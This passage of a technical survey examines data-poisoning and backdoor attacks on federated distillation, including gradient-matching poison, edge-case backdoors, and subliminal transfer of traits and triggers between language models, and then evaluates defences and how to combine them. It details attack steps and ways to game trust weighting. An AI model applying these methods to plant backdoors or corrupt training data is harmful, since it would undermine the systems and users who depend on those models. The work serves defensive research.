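Attackers needn't leave the direction of the update to chance. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered training images so that their gradient imitated a harmful one. The attacker wants the victim's model to misclassify one particular photo, for example to call a certain otter a dog. Adding the otter photo to the training set with the label "dog" would do it, but a person would notice. The attack instead runs as follows:

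1. The attacker trains or downloads a clean model and computes the gradient $g_{adv}$ that training on the otter labelled "dog" would produce.
2. The attacker picks a small share of the training images, all of them real dogs with correct labels.
3. The attacker alters these images slightly, within a fixed limit per pixel, to maximise the cosine between their combined training gradient and $g_{adv}$.
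4. The victim trains a new model from scratch on the whole dataset.

Geiping and colleagues also explained why this can work. They proved that if the training gradient keeps a positive cosine with $g_{adv}$ and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss at every step and ends near a point where that loss is flat. Du and colleagues used the same argument, with the client's loss in place of the attacker's, to show that the gradient check protects the local loss, and a single update can satisfy the conditions of both theorems.

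An update can follow the attacker's gradient $g_{adv}$ in part and still agree with the client's gradient $g_{loc}$, unless the two point in exactly opposite directions. How closely it can match both depends on the angle between them. Suppose they conflict, with a cosine of $-\rho$. The direction halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ with each, which is 0.67 when $\rho$ is 0.1 and still 0.5 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

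The local gradient can still conflict with $g_{adv}$, which gives the check some value. When Geiping and colleagues tracked a model training on clean data, the cosine between its gradient and $g_{adv}$ became negative after the first phase of training. A client with plenty of otter data might therefore reject poison that imitates only $g_{adv}$. To pass the check, the attacker would have to find a compromise between $g_{adv}$ and the client's local gradient, which means estimating the local gradient. Data similar to the client's might be enough for that, but no one seems to have tried.

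In ordinary training, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on an 18-layer network (ResNet-18), compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, it succeeded in 80% of trials with 0.05% of the images poisoned, and making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped its images, as most people do, the success rate in one test dropped from 100% to 32.5%, but it recovered to 91% once the attacker allowed for this while making the poison.

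*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to backdoors. Here $g_{adv}$ comes from many images that carry a trigger patch and the attacker's label, but the poisoned images contain no patch. The attacker alters the images with the largest gradients and retrains its own model several times during the process, so that the poison works on a model that has already learned from it. Each step helped, and together they raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

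A client that searched the public data for a suspicious patch would find nothing. None of the defences that Souri and colleagues tested worked well without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. The two strongest cut the attack's success rate to between 13% and 15%, but also cut accuracy to between 70% and 72%.

Federated clients are harder to poison when their architectures differ. Poison that Souri and colleagues made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on two other architectures. Poison made on a mixture of architectures succeeded 54% of the time on average when the mixture left out the victim's architecture, and 73% when it was included. A malicious server that knows roughly which architectures its clients use could make poison on such a mixture.

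Neither team designed its poison to pass a gradient check, and in both cases the victims trained on fixed labels. Distillation would replace those labels with the clients' consensus. If the honest clients recognise an altered dog as a dog with near certainty, the consensus is almost the same as the label, so the gradient should be close to the one the attacker planned. But if every client, including the victim, is that confident, the image would produce almost no gradient, because the victim already agrees with the consensus. The attacker would need images on which the victim and the consensus still differ, and there are fewer of these once a FedMD client has trained to convergence on the public data.

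### Rare inputs

Instead of a trigger, an attacker can use natural inputs that almost nobody has. Wang and colleagues call these edge cases, defined as inputs with a probability below some small value under the normal data. In their tests, malicious clients labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks in one case, and sevens from old Swedish church records as ones in another. Neither kind of image appears in the standard datasets.

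Their first theorem shows how completely such a backdoor can escape the client's data. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a tiny alteration makes a trained model misclassify. If these exist for the rare inputs, then one layer of the network has a weight change $\Delta$ that produces the attacker's answers on the rare inputs and satisfies

$$\Delta\,h(x) = 0 \quad\text{for every ordinary input } x,$$

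where $h(x)$ is the signal that enters the layer. In the three-weight model, raising the trigger weight is a change of this kind. It alters no output on the ordinary data, so the local loss stays exactly the same, and $\Delta$ is exactly perpendicular to the local gradient. An attacker only has to add a little ordinary knowledge to make the inner product positive.

The theorem assumes that the signals $h(x)$ of all the inputs, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many units as there are inputs. A layer with 512 units can't meet this condition for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but it could for a client with 400 labelled images, so the theorem best fits clients with small datasets. The theorem also establishes only that a harmful weight change exists, not that training on public data would produce it.

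The theorem also limits the attacker. If the layer responds to rare inputs in nearly the same way as to ordinary ones, the attacker needs a large change, which a length cap would slow down. This is one reason attackers prefer inputs that look unusual.

Wang and colleagues give two further results on searching a finished model for backdoors. First, deciding whether a network agrees with a reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. Second, a backdoor can occupy such a small share of the possible inputs that a gradient-based search would almost certainly miss it. The printed proof sketch for the second result sets a threshold of 1/2 on the average pixel, which half of all random inputs exceed, but raising it to 3/4 gives the claimed result. Both are worst-case results, and a defender who has some idea of what the rare inputs look like has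 a better chance of finding the backdoor.

In the experiments, one attacker took part in every tenth round. Attackers who kept their updates within the length limit got past every defence in the main comparison. Attackers who only changed their training data still got past length clipping, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they inserted the backdoor gradually. Capped updates should add up in this way if each has the same harmful part.

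The same experiments show that rejecting unfamiliar knowledge can exclude correct knowledge too. The Krum rule kept out the attacker, who labelled Southwest planes as trucks. But it also never chose an update from the ten honest clients who held correctly labelled images of those planes and could have corrected him.

Honest labels on the rare inputs weakened the attack, although it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of those inputs. A distillation client that held such correctly labelled inputs would have a local gradient that opposes the backdoor, so the check could detect the conflict. Rare inputs are also less useful to an attacker who controls only the public data. If honest clients recognise a Southwest plane as a plane, the consensus on it is correct and training on it helps. The attacker would have to find rare inputs that honest clients already get wrong, perhaps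 sevens in an old style of handwriting that most of them read as ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the public data has contained something that pointed towards the backdoor, but it may not have to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

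Their theorem covers a student that starts from the same parameters $\theta_0$ as its teacher. According to Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, it says that a single distillation step then agrees with the gradient of the trait that the teacher learned. The notation used here gives a short version of the argument. Let the teacher take one small step $-\epsilon g_T$ from $\theta_0$. On any input, its prediction then differs from the student's by about $-\epsilon A J g_T$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax. Putting this into the formula for $g_{KD}$ gives

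$$g_T\cdot g_{KD} \;\approx\; \frac{\epsilon}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\big(J(x)\,g_T\big)^{\top}A(x)\,\big(J(x)\,g_T\big)\;\ge\;0,$$

because $v^\top A v$ is never negative. The public inputs can be anything at all, including noise.

If the teacher learned the client's own task, the distillation gradient will tend to agree with $g_{loc}$ even on meaningless public data, so passing the check doesn't show that the public data was good. If the teacher also learned a backdoor, $g_T$ is the sum of a useful part and a harmful part. The useful part can be enough for the update to pass the check, and the student then moves along both parts.

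Kitkana and Arora measured the effect over many steps, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Their teacher learned to classify MNIST digits and had three extra outputs that nobody trained. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned only to match the three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly. The mean cosine between its distillation gradient and the digit-task gradient was only 0.0075, and the inner product was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora projected out the part of the distillation gradient that agreed with the digit-task gradient at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

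That projection works as a defence if the client knows what it wants to avoid learning. It requires the gradient of the unwanted trait, and the client can't compute a backdoor's gradient without already having the trigger.

Backdoors can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A copy of the original model then learned from number sequences that contained neither names nor French. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from unrelated text, but only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities, which federated distillation usually shares. When it was trained on the words the teacher produced, it learned the format of the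 answers but none of the function.

The test closest to a federated image classifier found much less transfer. It comes from *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which mainly studied quantum models but ran ordinary networks for comparison. Teacher and student started from the same clean model. The teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing images, and the student learned only to match the teacher's predictions on handwritten digits. With convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, essentially none of the confusion reached the student. A tiny network with four hidden units passed on 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. Ordinary predictions on ordinary inputs seem to transmit much less than extra outputs on noise.

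### Do clients with different models have this problem?

The theorem doesn't apply to clients that design their own models, as in FedMD, because it compares the teacher's change in parameters with the student's, and different architectures have no parameters in common. Until recently, the experimental evidence was consistent with this limit, as Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models.

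In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small language models a preference for an animal, then trained other models, the students, on numbers the first models wrote. Some students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student. The table shows how many did, and how much their preference typically rose.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
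|---|---|---|
| Identical Pythia models | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The percentages also depend on the training settings the researchers tried, and a liking for an animal is simpler to pass on than a backdoor.

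Many federated clients do share a starting point, for instance when they all fine-tune the same downloaded model. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici et al., 2026) turns the effect into a training method for this case. In each round, 20 clients start from the same model, train on their own data and upload only their logits on random inputs, and the server trains the shared model to match them. The method reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, half a point below federated averaging, and 56.3% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below. The paper's analysis suggests that, close to the starting point, this distillation recovers the average of the clients' parameter changes in the directions that the random inputs reveal.

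If so, clients that start from the same weights may lose part of the protection that distillation seemed to offer. A backdoor one client has learned would enter the average much as it does in federated averaging, diluted by the number of honest clients, even if no public input contained the trigger. The effect should weaken as the clients' models drift apart. Fenoglio and colleagues leave open whether their method works at all for clients with different architectures.

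## What can be added to the check when public data is untrusted?

The most useful addition is control over the public inputs, because a client doesn't have to detect a harmful input that it never trains on. Other measures screen incoming knowledge or limit the damage after a client accepts it. Many of these rely on the same clean local data as the gradient check, or on public data that the attacker may have poisoned, so they can add less protection than they seem to. Nobody appears to have tested any of them together with a client's gradient check on poisoned public data, so the claims below about combinations are inferences.

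### Provenance and screening

Participants can record where each public input came from, agree on a fixed version of the dataset, and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The hash stops a server from swapping images later or sending different images to different clients, but it doesn't show that the original files were clean.

Clients should also choose each round's inputs at random, using a seed that no single participant controls. Suppose 100 of 50,000 public images are poisoned. A random draw of 5,000 would contain about ten poisoned images, or 0.2% of the draw. A malicious server that picked the images could include all 100 every round and raise the share to 2%.

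A small public set is easier to vet, and it may be enough. *Whom to Trust?* used 300 public images for one benchmark with ten classes and 80 for another. A group of hospitals could produce that many inputs from sources it controls. But the 80 images were a balanced sample of the benchmark's own training data, so they suited the task unusually well. One bad image in a set of 80 is also 1.25% of the data, a larger share than Ma and colleagues' backdoor needed, although one repeated image may teach a student less than many different ones.

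Clients that have to use data they didn't collect can screen it. Searching for a visible trigger would miss Sleeper Agent's poison, which contains no patch. A client could instead crop or blur each image and discard it if the prediction changes, since some alterations fool a model only when left intact. Attackers can design poison to withstand such changes, as Geiping and colleagues did for random crops and flips.

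Clients could compare predictions from models with different architectures and drop inputs on which the models strongly disagree. This may work better, because Souri and colleagues' poison often failed on architectures it wasn't made for. But it would also remove many photos of lions when only a few clients have lions in their data, so screening has the same bias against new knowledge as the gradient check.

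### Distillation without public data

Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CRAD*, removed both the public dataset and the server. Each round works as follows:

1. Every client sends the others a copy of its model. For each class, it also reports how many training and validation examples it has and how accurately it classifies the validation examples.
2. The receiving client runs the other models on its own labelled images.
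3. For each class, it ignores peers with too few training examples, then drops those whose predictions are furthest from a weighted consensus.
4. It averages the remaining predictions, with more weight on peers whose reported accuracy is statistically more certain.
5. It trains on its own labels and the averaged predictions together.

With CRAD, ten clients with three different architectures and very uneven data reached 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.2% for a plain average of the peers and 71.7% for FedMD with 500 public images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 48.2%, 41.5% and 36.2%. All of these accuracies come from a single random seed. Each CRAD client sent 194 MB per round, compared with 0.38 MB for FedMD, but CRAD's rounds took about 21 seconds instead of 38.

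This design prevents an attacker from choosing the inputs. A client's own images normally contain no trigger, and in Jha and colleagues' experiment an ordinary backdoor almost never survived distillation on clean images. The client also has a label for every input, so it can compare a peer's prediction with the label. Because it holds each peer's model separately, it can reject one peer and keep the others, which a FedMD client can't do.

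The peers can still lie about their statistics. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a peer with reported accuracy $a$ on $n$ validation examples gets the weight

$$w = \frac{n+4}{\tilde a(1-\tilde a)}, \qquad \tilde a = \frac{an+2}{n+4}.$$

An honest peer with 80% accuracy on 100 examples gets a weight of about 620. A malicious peer that claims 99% accuracy on 10,000 examples can get up to 1,600 times as much. With eight such honest peers, the malicious one would make up 99.5% of the consensus used for filtering, so the honest peers would look like the outliers. The formula also gives more weight to certainty than to accuracy, so an honest peer that reports 0% accuracy on 100 examples gets almost nine times the weight of one that reports 80%. Bilbeisi and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on the filters to remove such peers, assuming that unreliable teachers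 are a minority. Their main experiments had no malicious peers.

A client could fix much of this by ignoring the reports and measuring each peer's accuracy on its own labelled data. This takes little extra computation because the client already runs the peers' models, but it can't measure accuracy on classes missing from its data. Sending whole models also gives up some of the privacy that distillation offered.

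### When the public data decides who is honest

Some defences use the public data to identify malicious clients. In *FedTKD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the server trains its own model on a labelled public dataset. For each class, the server measures the cosine similarity between each client's logits and its own, and uses these scores to divide the clients into two clusters. It keeps the cluster with higher accuracy on the public data, then removes any remaining client whose accuracy is well below average.

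This works when the public data is clean. Half the clients in the CIFAR-10 tests were malicious. From the first round, the clustering found those that altered their logits, but it took up to six rounds to separate clients whose models had trained on noisy data.

Chen and colleagues consider the server's model trustworthy because no client influences it, but anyone who poisons the public data influences it. Suppose 20% of the public examples contain a trigger and a false label, as in Li and colleagues' attack on FedMD. A clean client that classifies 90% of the other examples correctly and gives the true class for the triggered ones scores 72%. A client that has learned the backdoor scores 92%, so the server would trust the backdoored clients and exclude the clean ones.

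With only 1% of the examples poisoned, the gap shrinks to one point and the ranking may not change. The server can still spread the backdoor, because it sends its own logits to the clients whenever its prediction matches the label. If it has learned to classify deer images containing the trigger as frogs, its prediction matches the false label, so it doesn't use the clients' predictions.

### Weighting the knowledge that arrives

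The method in *Whom to Trust?*, called FedMOSAIC, has each client decide how much weight to give the consensus. The client measures its model's loss on the public data with the consensus labels, $L_{pub}$, and on its own data, $L_{priv}$, and weights the public loss by

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{L_{pub}-L_{priv}}{L_{priv}}\right).$$

If the private loss is 0.5 and the public loss is 1, the weight is 0.37. In a test with 30 clients whose data differed in both classes and image style, FedMOSAIC reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for clients training alone. The main experiments covered uneven data but no attackers.

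A small poisoned share would hardly affect this weight. If the public loss is 3 on the poisoned 1% of inputs and 0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.525 and the weight is still 0.95. Once the client has learned the poison, its loss on those inputs falls and the weight rises. The formula also works poorly for a client that has trained to convergence. With a private loss of 0.01 and a public loss of 0.1, the weight is about 0.0001, so the client almost entirely ignores the other clients.

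FedMOSAIC also weights each client's vote by a confidence score that the client itself reports. If 14 honest clients have scores of at most 1, a malicious client that reports a score of 15 can outvote all of them unless the server limits the scores.

Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, avoid public data by giving each client a large private model and a small proxy model. The server averages the proxies, and each client then distils the average into its private model using its own images. For each image, the client calculates an "energy", which is high when the private model and the proxy confidently disagree. If $p$ and $q$ are their predictions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, the energy is

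$$E = \frac{\tfrac12\big(D_{KL}(p\|q)+D_{KL}(q\|p)\big)}{H(p)+H(q)}.$$

The client subtracts the batch's average energy from each image's energy, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and converts the result $z$ into a weight of $1/(1+e^{z})$. The weight therefore depends on how an image compares with the rest of the batch. If the proxy is equally wrong on 10% of the images and equally good on the rest, the bad images get a weight of 0.05. If it is wrong on half, the bad images get 0.27. If it is equally wrong on every image, they all get 0.5, so a completely corrupted proxy keeps half its influence.

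Among the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared on classification, FedeKD was best at avoiding drops in performance relative to local training when the clients' data differed most. The benchmark settings included no malicious clients. The gate would also miss a backdoored proxy that behaves normally on clean images. Averaging the proxies' parameters brings back the risk that a single client sends an enormous update.

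*RIFLE* (Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues, 2026) puts the test on the server. The server measures the KL divergence $D_i$ between client $i$'s predictions on public data and the server's, and weights the client in proportion to $1/(1+D_i)$. It also treats a client as suspicious if the divergence grows from one round to the next. The server first trains its model on the labelled public data, even though RIFLE is meant to validate clients without labels, so it has the same problem as FedTKD if that data is poisoned.

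The change in divergence can also mislead the server. Suppose there are two classes, the server and four honest clients all predict $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a malicious client predicts $(0.1, 0.9)$. The malicious client's divergence is 1.76, so it gets about 8% of the total weight, and the aggregate becomes roughly $(0.83, 0.17)$. If the server matches this aggregate and every client repeats its prediction, the malicious client's divergence falls to 1.31 while the honest clients' rises slightly, so the server would suspect the honest clients. Training on the public labels as well would reduce this effect, but only if the labels are correct.

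In tests with malicious clients, RIFLE held the attack success rate to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100, with accuracies of 78% and 45%. The paper doesn't state what share of clients was malicious. Its text and chart also give different rates for how often the server wrongly rejected honest clients. For RIFLE on CIFAR-10, the rate is 5% in the text and 7% in the chart. For a competing method on CIFAR-100, it is 23% in the text and 13% in the chart.

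### Comparing clients without public data

*LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that needs no data. Each client starts from random inputs and adjusts them until its own model gives high scores to chosen classes. It then averages the model's logits for each class. With ten classes, this produces a "fingerprint" of 100 numbers. The server compares the fingerprints to find clients whose models behave differently from the rest, using existing rules such as Krum that normally compare parameters.

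Tijani and colleagues tested four attacks that planted backdoors or changed labels, with 17% to 20% of each round's clients malicious. In all 11 settings where the attack worked without a defence, the fingerprint versions kept its success rate below 20%. For example, a one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 10% with the fingerprint version of Krum. Creating the fingerprint took each client between 78% and 217% as much computation as a round of local training.

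These clients all had similar data and averaged their parameters, so the results may not hold for distillation among clients with different classes. The clients also calculate their own fingerprints, and nobody tested what happens when a malicious client sends a false one. Even an honest fingerprint misses some changes, much as the gradient check does. Tijani and colleagues note that in a network with 4.9 million parameters, more than four million independent directions of change leave the fingerprint the same to first order.

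Because the fingerprint doesn't depend on public data, an attacker can't corrupt it the way poisoned labels corrupt FedTKD's reference. But if every client has learned the same backdoor from the public data, their fingerprints will match and the server will find no outlier.

### Limiting damage after acceptance

Other defences assume that some harmful updates will get through. In 2021, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, asked why an attack on a shared model can last for many rounds after the attackers stop. Let $\delta$ be the change the attack made to the parameters. After one step of ordinary local training, it becomes approximately

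$$\delta \leftarrow (I-\eta H)\,\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the local loss. If $H\delta = 0$, local training doesn't reduce the change at all. The earlier classifier with three weights shows how this happens. The third feature is zero in all of the client's own photos, so the Hessian's entries for the trigger weight are also zero.

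In FL-WBC, clients therefore add random noise during local training to parameters whose gradients barely change between steps. This largely removed the attack's effect on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they didn't. There was almost no loss of accuracy. The attackers had taught the shared model to misclassify particular images, so the results don't directly show how well the defence removes a backdoor with a trigger.

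FL-WBC is a natural addition because it adds noise in directions that the gradient check ignores, but noise is a crude remedy. If the trigger weight is 0.9 and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, the weight drops below zero only 16% of the time. The noise also damages useful knowledge about missing classes, such as a weight for manes. An attacker can install a backdoor strong enough to survive the noise without predicting it, contrary to Sun and colleagues' argument that attackers can't adapt because the noise is unpredictable.

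*FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) prepares the client's model for bad updates. The client changes some labels in a batch, takes a trial step on the false labels, and calculates how to correct the resulting model. It applies that correction to the original model, which should make it less sensitive to false information. The client then learns from the shared model through a small extra classifier attached to an intermediate layer, since later layers tend to memorise errors more easily.

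The client also mixes the shared model's prediction with the true label, weighting the prediction by the cosine similarity between the two. If the label is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the prediction is $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, the cosine is 0.27, and the training target without the method's sharpening step is $(0.78, 0.19, 0.03)$. This requires a trustworthy label for each input, so a client can't do it with unlabelled public data.

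With 20% of clients training on false labels, FedDefender raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.8% to 78.2% under plain averaging, and from 73.1% to 81.9% when the server used Multi-Krum. In one test of a stronger attack, adding FedDefender to the server's defence raised accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.0%. All the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. The main results include no comparison without attackers, so part of the gain may come from better training on uneven data.

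Hong, Zeng and colleagues studied poisoned teachers in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023). In data-free distillation, the student lacks the teacher's training data and learns from synthetic or unrelated images instead, which can still pass on the teacher's backdoor. Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, compares the teacher with altered copies of itself to find and suppress suspicious synthetic images. Late in training, it searches the student for inputs that act like triggers and trains the student to ignore them. This search can find a trigger that is absent from the client's data, which the gradient check can't do. However, the method deals with one poisoned teacher, not a consensus among many clients, and the search can miss an unusual trigger.

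Later work has developed these ideas separately. HYDRA-FL (2024) uses early-layer distillation, and Fu and colleagues (2026) rewrite suspicious prompts. Neither deals with altered public images that honest clients misclassify.

### Which combinations cover different failures?

A gradient check and a local validation loss both depend on the client's clean data, so both miss triggers that this data lacks, though a validation loss still helps with long updates and overfitting. FedDefender's label comparison and FedeKD's gate also miss these triggers because they judge the shared knowledge on the client's own images. Two tests that each miss 20% of harmful updates together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same updates.

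FedTKD and RIFLE add little protection against poisoned public labels, because in both methods the server learns from those labels. Median aggregation, ExpGuard and LIBRA depend on most clients being right, so they help against a minority of dishonest clients but not when an altered image causes nearly all clients to make the wrong prediction.

A better combination uses measures that rely on different assumptions. The clients could vet a small public set, combine their predictions with a robust rule, and each apply a gradient check with a length cap. Vetting the inputs makes hidden triggers less likely, the robust rule limits the influence of clients that send false predictions, and the check catches much of what would harm the client's own classes. A corrupt server could still replace the consensus with one that passes the check, so the clients would also need proof that the server combined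 the predictions correctly. A trigger search on the finished model could catch some of the triggers that get past these measures.

Combining CRAD with a separate check on each peer would remove the need for both public data and a server. The combination would depend heavily on the client's own labels, and it would still not check knowledge about classes missing from the client's data.

| Measure | What it trusts | What it covers | Main cost | Evidence |
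|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and a small vetted set | Whoever collects the inputs | Poisoned or swapped public inputs | Labour, less varied data | Small sets worked without attackers |
| Screening public inputs | That poison behaves unusually | Simple altered inputs | Loses unusual honest inputs | Indirect, and attackers adapted to crops and flips |
| CRAD | Peers' reported statistics | Removes public inputs and the server | 194 MB sent per client per round | Uneven data only |
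| FedTKD | Labelled public data | Clients that falsify logits | Training a server model | Half the clients malicious, clean public data |
| FedMOSAIC | Local loss and reported confidence | A consensus that is broadly unhelpful | One extra number per public input | Uneven data only |
| FedeKD | The client's private model | Isolated bad predictions | A second model per client | Uneven data only |
| RIFLE | A server model trained on public labels | Clients that falsify logits | Training a server model | Malicious clients, share not stated |
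| LIBRA | Honest fingerprints and a sound majority | Clients with poisoned models | 78% to 217% of a local training round | 17% to 20% malicious, similar data, shared parameters |
| FL-WBC | That noise outweighs the attack | Lasting effects of accepted attacks | May erase new knowledge | Targeted attacks, shared parameters |
| FedDefender | The client's own labels | Attacks on overall accuracy | Extra training steps and a classifier | 20% malicious, no backdoors |
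| Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD | Its search for hidden triggers | A backdoored teacher | Extra searching and retraining | One teacher, not federated |
| Local validation loss | The client's clean data | Long updates that harm known classes | Labelled examples held back from training | Filters of this kind exist, but share the check's blind spot |
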